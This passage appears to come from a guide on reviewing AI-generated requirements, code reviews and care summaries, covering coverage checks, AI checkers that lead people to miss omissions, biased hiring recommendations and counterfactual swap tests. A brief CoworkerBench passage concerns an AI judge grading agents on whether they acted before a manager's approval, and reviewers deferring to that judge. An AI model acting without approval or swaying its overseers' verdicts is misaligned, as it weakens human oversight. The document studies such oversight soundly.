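Reviewers can judge most of the 13 criteria in the Quality User Story framework from the stories themselves, such as whether each story has a role, sticks to one feature, avoids ambiguous words and differs from the others. To judge completeness, they need to know what the list should have contained. Even the framework defines completeness in terms of features, counting a set of stories as complete if building it produces "a feature-complete application". The council's portal could meet this definition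 even if a phone app were the only way to sign in.

An analyst who reads 40 well-formed user stories and finds nothing to correct can easily assume the set is complete. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, cite evidence that people trust a text more when it is easier to read, whether or not its content is valid. They also point out that needs people have never put into words are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. A generated draft may therefore be weakest on those needs, and a reviewer couldn't tell this from its style. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) also warns that generated requirements can look plausible but be incomplete, and recommends spelling out exceptions and measurable acceptance criteria.

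Very little research examines whether reviewers notice bias in generated requirements. Breaux and Singhal find that most studies treat the requirements as the end product and do not examine what happens when people use them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) concerns a different arrangement, in which people inspect requirements with an AI's help. No published experiment appears to remove a group of users from a set of generated stories, or rank one group's wishes too highly, and then count how many reviewers object.

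The expectation that reviewers will often miss such problems is therefore an inference from studies of people who were not reviewing user stories. The app designers gave more weight to wishes labelled as requirements, the estimators could not disregard obsolete requirements, and the clinicians found only half of the important omissions in medical summaries. Analysts might do much better if they know the residents well, or worse if they are hurried.

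### The coverage check

A coverage check compares the stories with a list of the people the system will affect. As with a summary, reviewers should draw up this list before they read the draft. Requirements fixation is another reason to do this, if it affects reviewers as it seems to affect designers.

The list should include people who will depend on the system without using it, and draw on more than the material the AI received. For a public service, useful sources include the eligibility rules, complaints, and records of people who apply by post or telephone. Staff who deal with the public may think of groups that an analyst would not. An AI system can suggest more groups afterwards, as Gemini did with the privacy advocate. But if the model that wrote the stories also writes the only list, the stories and the list may have the same gaps.

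For each group, the reviewer goes through the steps a person has to complete and looks for a story that makes each step possible. Searching for the group's name is not enough, because a story can mention disabled residents without helping someone who uses a screen reader. The search could also miss stories that help that person but don't mention disability.

When a step has no story, the reviewer looks in the source material. If people described the need there, the AI left it out, and the reviewer can write the missing story. If the need isn't there, someone has to ask the people concerned. A plausible story written without asking them would be a guess, and the reviewer is supposed to be looking for guesses in the AI's draft.

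Several stories about the same need can make it look more important than it is, so the reviewer should merge overlapping stories before comparing priorities. The reviewer can also ask what would happen to each group if developers never implemented its story, since this would mildly inconvenience some people but prevent others from using the service at all.

A coverage check does not reveal stories that nobody asked for, which the reviewer finds by tracing each story back to the source. It also does not show whether the AI would write different stories for a man and a woman in the same situation, which requires a counterfactual swap test. Finally, it misses any group that nobody thought to include on the list.

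#### Example (invented): the council's 40 stories

The analyst first checks the form of the 40 stories. Each names a role, a goal and a reason, and describes one feature in clear language. None contradicts another. If the review ended here, all 40 would go to the developers.

Thirty-four of the stories begin "As a resident" and four begin "As a benefits officer". The other two are for a carer who wants to save a relative's details and a disabled resident who wants larger text. Someone skimming the list could conclude from these two that the AI had covered carers and disabled people.

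Before opening the file, however, the analyst had listed the groups who would need the portal, using the benefit rules, last year's complaints and a conversation with the telephone team. The analyst now follows each group from finding the form to receiving a decision. These are five of the groups:

| Group | What the stories offer | Where someone gets stuck | What the transcripts contain |
|---|---|---|---|
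| Residents with a smartphone | Most of the 40 stories | Nowhere | Detailed comments from most interviewees |
| Residents without a smartphone | Nothing specific | Signing in | All three interviewees raised the problem |
| People applying for a relative | Saving the relative's details | Signing in, because the code goes to the relative's phone | All four interviewees raised the problem |
| Screen-reader users | Larger text, which does not help them | Unknown | Very little |
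| People who read little English | Nothing | Reading the form | Nothing |

The analyst writes two new stories based on the transcripts, one for residents who need to sign in without a smartphone and one for carers who need to sign in without their relative's phone. The analyst doesn't specify how the portal should do this, because the developers may know of several ways.

The analyst has too little evidence to write a story for screen-reader users or for people who read little English. The analyst asks the council to interview people from both groups and tells the developers that the list is not final.

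The priorities also need correcting. Eight of the 40 stories are about signing in by phone, with separate ones for fingerprints, face recognition and remembering the device, and the AI has put all eight at the top. The analyst merges them into two. When tracing the stories to the transcripts, the analyst also finds that no interviewee mentioned the chat service, and moves that story to a separate file so that it can't inflate the developers' estimates.

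The list now has 35 stories. Only three of the 60 interviewees lacked a smartphone, so a ranking by number of mentions would put their story near the bottom. The analyst puts it at the top because those residents can't apply online without it. She also adds an acceptance criterion that someone with a library computer and no phone must be able to sign in.

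## Inspecting requirements and code with an AI checker

Before the 35 remaining user stories go to the developers, the council's analyst could ask an AI system to check them for problems, as many software teams already do with code. The checker's list of problems is also AI-generated and can be wrong or incomplete, though a checker may seem safer than an AI author because it gives people reasons to question a draft. In two controlled experiments, people with an ordinary AI checker did no better at finding known problems than people who worked alone.

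### Students inspecting requirements with ChatGPT

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, by Broccia, Arora and colleagues, reports a crossover experiment, in which every participant worked both with and without the AI. Thirty-four computer engineering undergraduates in Florence inspected the requirements for two simple video games. They all read 40 requirements for Arkanoid in the first session and 39 for Snake in the second, a week later. Half used ChatGPT in the first session and the other half in the second.

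The students looked for "requirements smells", which are signs that a requirement may cause trouble later. They had definitions and examples of nine kinds, including subjective words such as "user-friendly", unclear pronouns, and numbers that contradict another requirement. The Arkanoid document contained 21 smells and the Snake document 19.

The researchers scored detection with F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms:

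F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

A student who correctly flags 12 of 21 smells and raises eight false alarms would have an F1 score of 24 ÷ (24 + 8 + 9), or 59%. The researchers calculated F1 separately for each kind of smell and averaged the nine results. Each document had only about two smells of each kind, so one miss could change a student's score considerably.

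Students scored about 8% lower with ChatGPT than without it, and their inspections took about as long. Once they had found a smell, they were equally good with or without ChatGPT at judging whether it was harmful.

The evidence that ChatGPT lowered the scores is fairly weak. The 95% credibility intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true averages, overlap. A real difference can exist even when intervals overlap, but Broccia and colleagues treat overlap as a sign of no effect on time while still concluding that ChatGPT harmed detection. A safer conclusion is that ChatGPT did not help these students and may have made them worse at detecting smells. A lower F1 score can also come from either missing more smells or raising more false alarms, so the result doesn't establish that the students caught a smaller share of the smells.

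Both groups scored higher in the second session. Those who had started without ChatGPT improved by about 12%, and those who had started with it by about 7% (the paper's summary box gives 6%). The researchers suggest that early help from AI may slow down learning. But the group that improved more was also the one using ChatGPT in the second session, so the averages alone would suggest that ChatGPT had helped them. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of starting with it, but with two groups and two sessions, the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

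Broccia and colleagues think the students may have left part of the inspection to ChatGPT. This is plausible, but the paper does not report what ChatGPT told them or how often they followed its advice. The students were novices using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in May 2025, and experienced analysts with current models might do much better. None of the nine smells was a missing requirement, so the experiment did not test whether a checker helps people notice needs that a document leaves out.

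### Developers who started from an automated review

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review short programs and recorded where they looked. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic.

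The developers did some reviews from scratch. For others, they started with a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In a third condition, the starting review listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review themselves but told the developers that an AI had generated it.

| 24 reviews in each condition | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
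|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time in minutes, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. These developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the chance of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the review halved or doubled the odds.

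ChatGPT's review led developers to report more problems, but many of the extra ones were minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2. Among the rest, those that people found on their own averaged 1.8 and those from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. ChatGPT also missed serious errors, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

Individual developers commented on a similar number of lines in all three conditions. But those given an automated review tended to comment on the same lines, mostly ones the review had flagged. A second reviewer will therefore add less if both reviewers start from the same automated review.

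Even a complete and correct list did not save developers a statistically significant amount of time, probably because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Developers with the complete list found about twice as many planted problems as the others, but confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so it was a poor guide to how much a review had missed.

No one appears to have published a direct replication with newer models. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* still cites this result when it warns that AI assistance can draw attention to the easier problems. In a newer survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that AI review improves quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with their reviews.

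### Judging again after seeing the AI's verdict

The developers never reviewed the same program with and without ChatGPT's comments. In *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, participants with software engineering backgrounds judged the same requirements twice. They first judged them on their own, then said whether they agreed with the verdicts and explanations of Llama 2, an older language model.

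One set had ten requirements for a stopwatch app. At least four people judged each one against nine criteria, such as whether it was complete, testable and limited to one aspect of the system. The majority's opinion counted as the human verdict, and a requirement without a clear majority counted as flawed.

Llama 2 flagged flaws in 50 of the 90 combinations of requirement and criterion. The human verdict differed from Llama 2's on 25 of those 50 before people saw its answers, and on only five afterwards, so about 20 of the 90 human verdicts changed. Lubos and colleagues do not report how many individuals changed their minds.

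They also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.75 for the stopwatch app and from 0.05 to 0.22 for a smart-home project with 63 requirements, where people still rejected about two thirds of the flaws Llama 2 reported. The exact size of the shift for the stopwatch app is uncertain because the second-round figures don't quite fit together. Five disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.89, not 0.75.

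Lubos and colleagues assume that Llama 2 helped people correct their assessments. That may be true, but nobody independently established which requirements were flawed. One criterion was that a requirement should be limited to a single aspect of the system. Llama 2 classified all ten stopwatch requirements as failing this criterion. Working alone, people had thought that seven met it, including one that only described tapping a Start button. They still rated all of Llama 2's explanations on this criterion as plausible.

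People also withdrew objections of their own. In the first round, they identified three flaws in the stopwatch requirements that Llama 2 had not flagged. In the smart-home project, about a quarter of the flaws they identified were ones Llama 2 had not flagged. In the second round, they identified no flaws in either project beyond those Llama 2 had flagged. Some of the withdrawn objections may have been mistaken, but withdrawing a correct one was an omission error.

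A team that evaluates a checker by asking reviewers whether they agree with it will probably overrate it. Using the human verdicts as the standard raised the share of Llama 2's reported flaws that counted as real from 50% to 88% for the stopwatch app, although Llama 2's answers had not changed.

A more recent set of reviews used much newer models. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in simulated office jobs and used an AI judge to decide whether each agent met specific expectations, such as not offering an advertiser a new broadcast slot before the sales manager approves it. Ten people, two for each task, reviewed the judge's rulings in three stages.

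| Rulings reviewed by two people | Before seeing the AI's ruling | After seeing it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers overruled the AI | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| The reviewers disagreed with each other | 90 | 56 | 12 |

Based on the published agreement rates, these counts come from roughly 940 rulings. Both reviewers had independently rejected 20 rulings, but after they saw the AI's decisions, at least 14 of those no longer had two votes against them. The final 20 may include different rulings, because the reviewers also settled many of their disagreements through discussion.

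The judge's evidence may have persuaded reviewers for good reasons, no comparison group reconsidered its answers without seeing the rulings, and the counts are small. But if the reviewers had dropped their objections only because the AI was right, discussion should not have produced so many new objections. Barres and colleagues say that seeing the rulings could only have drawn the reviewers' answers towards the judge's.

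### How a list produces omission errors

Reviewers who see the AI's output first can miss corrections they would have made alone, as with the candidate answers in Shi and colleagues' study. When the output is a list of findings, this is partly because of where reviewers look. Each finding gives them a specific thing to check and its location, but they have no similar guide to where unlisted problems might be or when they have searched enough. After working through 12 findings, a reviewer may feel that they have inspected the whole document, though they have checked only 12 places in it.

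The share of problems a reviewer finds depends on how they treat both listed and unlisted problems:

share found = s × k + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of problems on the list, k is the share of those that the reviewer keeps, and u is the share of unlisted problems that the reviewer finds unaided. In the code review experiment, s was 42% and the developers found about 50% of all problems. If they kept every planted problem that was on the list, u was only about 14%. Developers without an AI review found half of all problems. If those with an AI review had found half of the unlisted problems, their total would have been 71%. The unlisted problems may have been harder to find, so attention may not explain the whole gap.

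A better checker increases the total number of problems found but can make reviewers more likely to miss particular kinds. Suppose a document has 100 problems, ten of which are missing needs that the checker never lists. A reviewer working alone finds half of each kind, so 50 problems, including five missing needs. With a checker that lists 80 of the other 90 problems, the reviewer finds all 80 but only 14% of the unlisted problems (the same u as before). That makes about 83 problems, but only one or two of the missing needs.

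AI checkers may be weak at noticing missing material. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were deletions. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

AI checkers tend to miss omissions, but people don't seem to share this weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Human reviewers may therefore contribute most by looking for omissions.

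#### Example (invented): the confirmation message

The council's analyst runs the 35 stories through an AI checker, which returns 12 findings. One flags the word "promptly" as vague in this story: "As a resident, I want to receive a text message promptly after I apply, so that I know my application arrived."

The analyst changes it to "within five minutes" and moves on to the next finding. The story is now precise and testable, but someone who applies from a library computer and has no phone will never receive the confirmation. The analyst had added a criterion for that person to the sign-in story and could have noticed the same problem here, but the checker's finding directed attention to one word.

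### When a checker still helps

An AI checker is worth using when it finds much more than the reviewer would, even if the reviewer adds nothing. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code written by AI. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. Contractors who worked with the models caught about as many bugs as the models did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

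False alarms from an AI checker can also cause reviewers to miss problems. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a developer describes people who receive so many false alarms that they start to ignore the feedback and overlook real problems. Developers vary widely in how often they act on a checker's comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers across 300 open-source projects adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a much smaller share than they adopted from human reviewers. Neither figure measures how many problems the people and the AI both missed.

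Checkers also do better with explicit criteria. In *CoworkerBench*, five models assessed whether agents had handled their workdays well, using records of each day but not the list of expectations that the AI judge used for grading. Four rejected only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had marked as failures. The fifth, Astra 6.2, rejected 69%. When Astra 6.2 had the list, it agreed with the judge on 178 of 180 verdicts, although that test used different runs of the same tasks.

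Code shows a similar pattern. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on five short functions that each broke an industry rule, in fields such as tax and aviation maintenance. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on whether the model could infer the rule from the code. Five functions are too few to estimate a general catch rate. Still, the council's checker would have been more likely to catch the problem in the text-message story if the analyst had told it that every step must work for someone without a phone.

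Broccia and colleagues and Tufano and colleagues both recommend bringing in the AI after a person has finished inspecting, but neither experiment tested that order. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) provides some indirect support for it. The study compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 code changes with the reviews people had already written. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements people had suggested, so it was a poor substitute for human reviewers. But about 40% of the further problems it raised were meaningful, and a reviewer who had already written down their own findings could add those without losing any of their own.

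## Looking for inherited social bias

A reviewer may need to check whether an AI's drafts have inherited social bias, meaning that they treat some people worse because of their race, gender or another characteristic. Organisations often count on a person to remove this bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. In the paper's own experiment, people mostly passed the AI's bias on.

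### Screening candidates with a biased AI

Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States to complete four rounds of candidate screening. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them White and two either Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, which helped hide the study's purpose and showed which participants weren't paying attention. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships of student and cultural associations.

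The first round had no AI recommendations. The other three came in random order and included recommendations the researchers had written to imitate an AI system. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased, and one recommended candidates of only one race. The moderate bias either matched preferences the researchers had measured in three language models or reversed them. Participants screened candidates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, or low-status ones, such as housekeeper.

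Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of choices with a White majority, next to the share of the AI's recommendations that favoured White candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
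| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favoured other men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Only other men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With moderately biased recommendations, people's choices stayed within about six percentage points of the AI's. When the AI recommended only one group, people favoured that group 85% to 91% of the time. The round without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later rounds. However, the balanced recommendations also came in later rounds and produced no significant change.

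The four qualified candidates in the experiment were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI's recommendation break the tie. The results show that an AI's recommendation can determine which of several similar candidates gets an interview, which is enough to cause discrimination, but they don't show that people would interview a weaker candidate because an AI recommended them. The participants were also recruited online, and nobody had asked them to look for bias. Experienced recruiters who were asked to do so might do better, although hiring experience made no clear difference in this experiment.

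### What reduced the effect

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates rather than afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair categories, in this case racial groups with high or low status.

The paper's evidence is weaker than that suggests. Taking the test first raised preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was that people chose them less often for low-status jobs. The order of the tasks did significantly change how much job status affected people's choices. The test may therefore have made choices less stereotyped in general without making people any better at resisting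 a biased AI. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so a simpler reminder about stereotypes might work as well.

Among participants who later said the AI's recommendations had not been important to them, one-sided recommendations that matched a stereotype, such as only White men for a high-status job, changed choices by 4% on average. Equally one-sided recommendations that went against the stereotype changed them by 49.3%. These participants seem to have corrected for the familiar bias but not for the reverse bias. The analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations after making their choices, so some may have rated them unimportant because they had ignored them.

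Earlier studies disagree about whether people reduce an AI's bias or amplify it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which 260 people assessed German and Turkish candidates using recommendations from a biased AI. People relied on the recommendations less when they noticed the bias. Noticing the bias may therefore be the harder part of the reviewer's job.

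Reviewers can also add their own bias. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied decisions about whether to release criminal defendants before trial. They showed some participants a risk score from a model trained on historical data and examined whether people responded to the scores differently depending on the defendant's race. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2018) summarises the result as "inaccurate and biased responses". If people give the same score more weight for one group than another, their decisions can be unfair even when the scores are fair. An audit of the scores alone would miss this, so Green and Chen argue for evaluating the person and the algorithm together.

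Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that even if a risk score improves officials' predictions, it may lead them to give more weight to reducing risk and less to the other aims of a decision.

### When people are the worse judges of fairness

In the hiring experiment, people working alone chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates, so the AI made their choices less fair. By contrast, Shi and colleagues found that both kinds of AI assistance raised people's accuracy on their bias and fairness questions by more than 30 points.

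On the 58 held-out test questions, unassisted people answered 37.9% correctly. Accuracy rose to 69.0% when Sonnet supplied candidate answers and to 72.4% when Gemini divided the question into subtasks. Without any people, Gemini also scored 72.4% and Sonnet scored 84.5%. The published rates imply that Sonnet was right and the unassisted people were wrong on 31 of the 58 questions, and that the reverse was true on four.

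The kind of question may be part of the explanation. Shi and colleagues built the question set from legislation and medical sources, using a framework for cases in which groups should be treated differently. For example, a cancer screening guideline that applies only to women isn't discrimination. A reviewer who assumes that every difference between groups is unfair could wrongly change a correct draft. Shi and colleagues do not report how often people made this mistake.

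The result is also imprecise, because only 13 people answered the questions without assistance. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy on the test questions runs from 26% to 50%. Someone who doesn't know a medical guideline may still be good at noticing a stereotype in a summary. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that people judge bias better than a model does. A fairness reviewer needs to know the rules that apply to the documents or have a copy available.

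### Why one document cannot show the bias

A reviewer who knows the rules can still miss a bias that appears only across many documents. Each participant in the hiring experiment saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations. A recommendation for a White candidate looks the same whether the AI favours White candidates half the time or three quarters of the time, so even a careful participant could not have detected the moderate bias.

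Summaries present the same difficulty. Suppose an AI writes that a woman manages well despite her diagnoses. This may be a fair account of her record, but it is biased if the AI would have described a man with the same record as unable to cope. A reviewer who sees only the woman's summary can't check this.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared AI-generated summaries of records that were identical except for gender, using the records of older people receiving care from a London local authority. Google's Gemma model used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. That is a large relative difference, but Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so a care manager who read 100 of each would see the word, on average, four or five times for men and about three times for women.

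In ordinary work, the manager would also read about men and women with different needs. If more of the men's summaries mentioned complex needs, the men might simply be more ill.

The gender differences in Gemma's summaries came mainly from leaving out or softening women's health problems, so checking each summary for invented facts would not do much to catch them. Invented medical terms were also rare. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models in the study for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original records, and found that the models had added one 18 times in nearly 1.6 million opportunities.

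### The counterfactual swap test

A counterfactual swap test generates the same document twice with one attribute changed, such as the person's gender, and compares the results. It is based on a definition called counterfactual fairness, under which a system is fair to someone if its output would be the same had that attribute been different. For a given record and any feature of its summary, such as the word "complex", this means:

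Pr(feature appears | record written about a man) = Pr(feature appears | same record written about a woman)

The definition compares probabilities because a language model can write a different summary each time it runs. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* describes a swap test on answers to questions about end-of-life care. Graders thought the answers should not differ in 91% of the pairs, yet most of the pairs did differ in content. Some of those differences could be bias and some could be chance, so a tester needs to compare many pairs and check whether the differences tend in the same direction.

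Rickman's study shows how to run the test:

1. **Choose suitable records.** Rickman started with records for 3,046 older adults and used social workers' descriptions of each person's needs, between 200 and 500 words long. Rickman removed near-duplicates and texts that would not describe a comparable situation with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.
2. **Write the swapped version.** Llama 3, a model from Meta, first corrected spelling and punctuation. It then rewrote each text with the gender changed, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith and "woman" became "man".
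3. **Check that nothing else changed.** Rickman compared the number of sentences and the number of words in each, ignoring gendered words, and discarded pairs that didn't match. This left 617 pairs.
4. **Summarise both versions in the same way.** Four models summarised every text under six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries.
5. **Measure the differences.** Rickman compared the tone of the summaries, how often they used words about topics such as physical health, and how often they used each individual word. One of the three tools for scoring tone gave different scores to the original texts when only the gender changed, so Rickman rejected it.
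6. **Test for a consistent lean, then read the pairs.** Statistical tests show whether chance could explain a difference. Reading the summaries side by side shows what it might mean to someone who uses them.

Gemma and Llama 3 gave very different results on the same records:

| Number of terms used | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
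| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

All three of Gemma's differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. Gemma's gap was only about 5% for physical health terms and 8% for mental health terms, but individual pairs of summaries could differ greatly. One summary reported that a man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall, while the version about a woman mentioned "subsequent health complications". Another described an 84-year-old man with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, while the summary for a woman with the same record described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

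Rickman argues that differences like these could affect who gets care and how quickly, because councils allocate care according to need. The study did not test this on care workers, but the worry is reasonable, given that changes to the tone of product summaries affected what people said they would buy.

Both models date from 2024 and are small, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that a newer model isn't necessarily fairer, since Gemma had larger gender differences than two models from 2019. A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. An organisation should therefore run the test on its own kind of document, which for recruiters might be the résumé summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how a candidate's name changes the evaluation in such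 summaries.

#### Example (invented): "complex needs"

The council also uses AI to summarise social care records. Managers look for the phrase "complex needs" when deciding whom to assess first, so the analyst chooses that phrase before running a swap test. The AI summarises 200 records, each in a male and a female version.

| | Female version mentions complex needs | Female version does not |
|---|---|---|
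| **Male version mentions complex needs** | 30 | 44 |
| **Male version does not** | 20 | 106 |

The phrase appears in 74 of the male summaries (37%) and 50 of the female ones (25%), a gap of 12 percentage points.

The two versions agree in 136 pairs, which provide no evidence about the direction of any bias. They differ in the other 64. If gender made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the analyst would expect about 32 in each direction. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the actual split of 44 to 20 is from an even one:

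χ² = (44 − 20)² ÷ (44 + 20) = 576 ÷ 64 = 9.0

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. An exact calculation that treats the 64 pairs as coin tosses gives a probability of about 0.004 for a split at least this uneven. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 4 to 20 points, so the bias is probably real but its size is uncertain.

If the analyst had tried the swap on only one record, and it happened to be from one of the 20 pairs that went the other way, the AI would have seemed to favour women.

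Choosing the phrase in advance also matters. If the analyst had tested 50 unrelated phrases and reported only the most uneven, they would have had about an 18% chance of finding a probability of 0.004 or lower even if the AI had no gender bias. Rickman compared many words and adjusted the results for this.

Without the swapped versions, the analyst would need about 230 summaries of men and 230 of women to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. These numbers are enough only if the men and women had equal needs, which the analyst could not know.

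The test doesn't show which version of a summary is right, so the analyst reads the records behind the 64 pairs that differ. In most of the 44 where only the male version has the phrase, the record describes several conditions that make one another worse, so the male summary is right and the female one leaves something out. The council tells the AI to list every diagnosis and apply a written definition of complex needs, then repeats the test on new records to see whether the gap has closed.

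Asking managers to watch for gender bias would have been much less use, because they see only one version of each summary.

### What a swap test misses

A swap test changes details about the people in the source and compares the results, so it can't show that a group is missing from the source. If the council swapped the gender of everyone in its 60 interviews about the benefits portal, both summaries would still contain nothing from people who read little English. The council would need a coverage check to find that gap.

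Groups can also disappear from the output. In *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?*, Bano, Gunatilake and Hoda (2025) had GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot each write 50 profiles of software engineers. They copied each profile twice, once with the opposite gender and once with no gender, for a total of 300. Each model then shortlisted five candidates for each of four jobs, picked the best one, and generated images of the shortlisted candidates.

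According to the abstract, both models preferred male and Caucasian profiles, but their written choices were more mixed. When the profiles specified gender, GPT-4 shortlisted more men than women for three of the four jobs. When they did not, it shortlisted more of the originally female profiles for all four. Many of these shortlists split three to two, the most even split possible in a list of five. Copilot shortlisted more men for all four jobs when the profiles specified gender, but then picked a woman as the best candidate every time because it chose whoever was first on the list. Someone who saw only those four picks might have concluded that Copilot favoured women.

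The images give clearer evidence. GPT-4's images for the gender-neutral profiles showed no women across 20 places on the shortlists. Its images for the profiles with a gender included nobody the researchers classified as Black, Indigenous or Middle Eastern, although GPT-4 had chosen a Middle Eastern woman as the best candidate for the junior job. A reviewer who approved the images one at a time would have had no reason to object to any of them, but would easily have seen the pattern, without a statistical test, if they were all on one page.

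Bias already in the source can also pass a swap test, which only detects how the model responds to gender. Suppose a social worker wrote two lines about a woman's pain but would have written a paragraph about a man's. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" leaves the same two lines, so the two summaries may match while both understate the pain.

The two versions should sometimes differ. The graders in the palliative care study thought about 9% of the paired answers ought to. Rickman removed cases of domestic violence and sex-specific illness because a swap would not have produced a comparable person, so the study can't show how the models summarise these cases, where a biased summary could do serious harm.

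Changing a name can cause a different problem, because names don't reliably signal a single characteristic. A reader or a model may associate a name with age or class as well as race, or with no group at all. A tester who changes only the name may not know which characteristic caused a difference, or whether the model detected the change at all. Wilson and colleagues added association memberships to their résumés partly for this reason.

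A serious fault can be too rare to reach statistical significance. BART, one of the 2019 models that Rickman tested, used the word "unwise" 12 times about women and five times about men. Chance could easily explain that difference. But in one pair of summaries, only the woman's said that she continued to make unwise decisions about her care. Rickman notes that even one such sentence could affect how a care professional treats someone. A tester should therefore read the pairs that differ most, even when the totals look balanced.

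## How reviewers take on the AI's leanings

Coverage checks and swap tests both rely on a person to decide whether a gap or a difference matters. That person may have worked with the same AI for months. If they have adopted its leanings, their approval is no longer an independent check, because they would now make the same choice without the AI.

### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In the first of three experiments, 169 psychology students judged whether images of made-up tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones (half the students learned the opposite rule). About half the students also saw a label above each image that they believed was an AI's diagnosis.

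The AI's label was right on 50 of the 60 samples. The other ten had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and the AI labeled all of them positive. None of these appeared in the first ten trials, so students had time to start trusting the AI. Students with the AI misclassified 2.21 of the ten samples on average, compared with 0.69 for students without it, which means those with the AI caught about 78% of its errors.

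Students in the group with the AI varied widely in how many of these errors they made. The standard deviation was 3.17, larger than the mean, so many probably made few or none while some followed the AI nearly every time. Those who made more of these errors also rated the AI as more accurate and more helpful, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed it was wrong.

In the other two experiments, some participants lost the AI's help partway through. In one, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it, while 99 worked alone throughout. In the other, 98 people classified 40 samples with the AI and then 40 alone, while 99 worked alone first and then with the AI. People who started with the AI kept making its errors when they worked alone.

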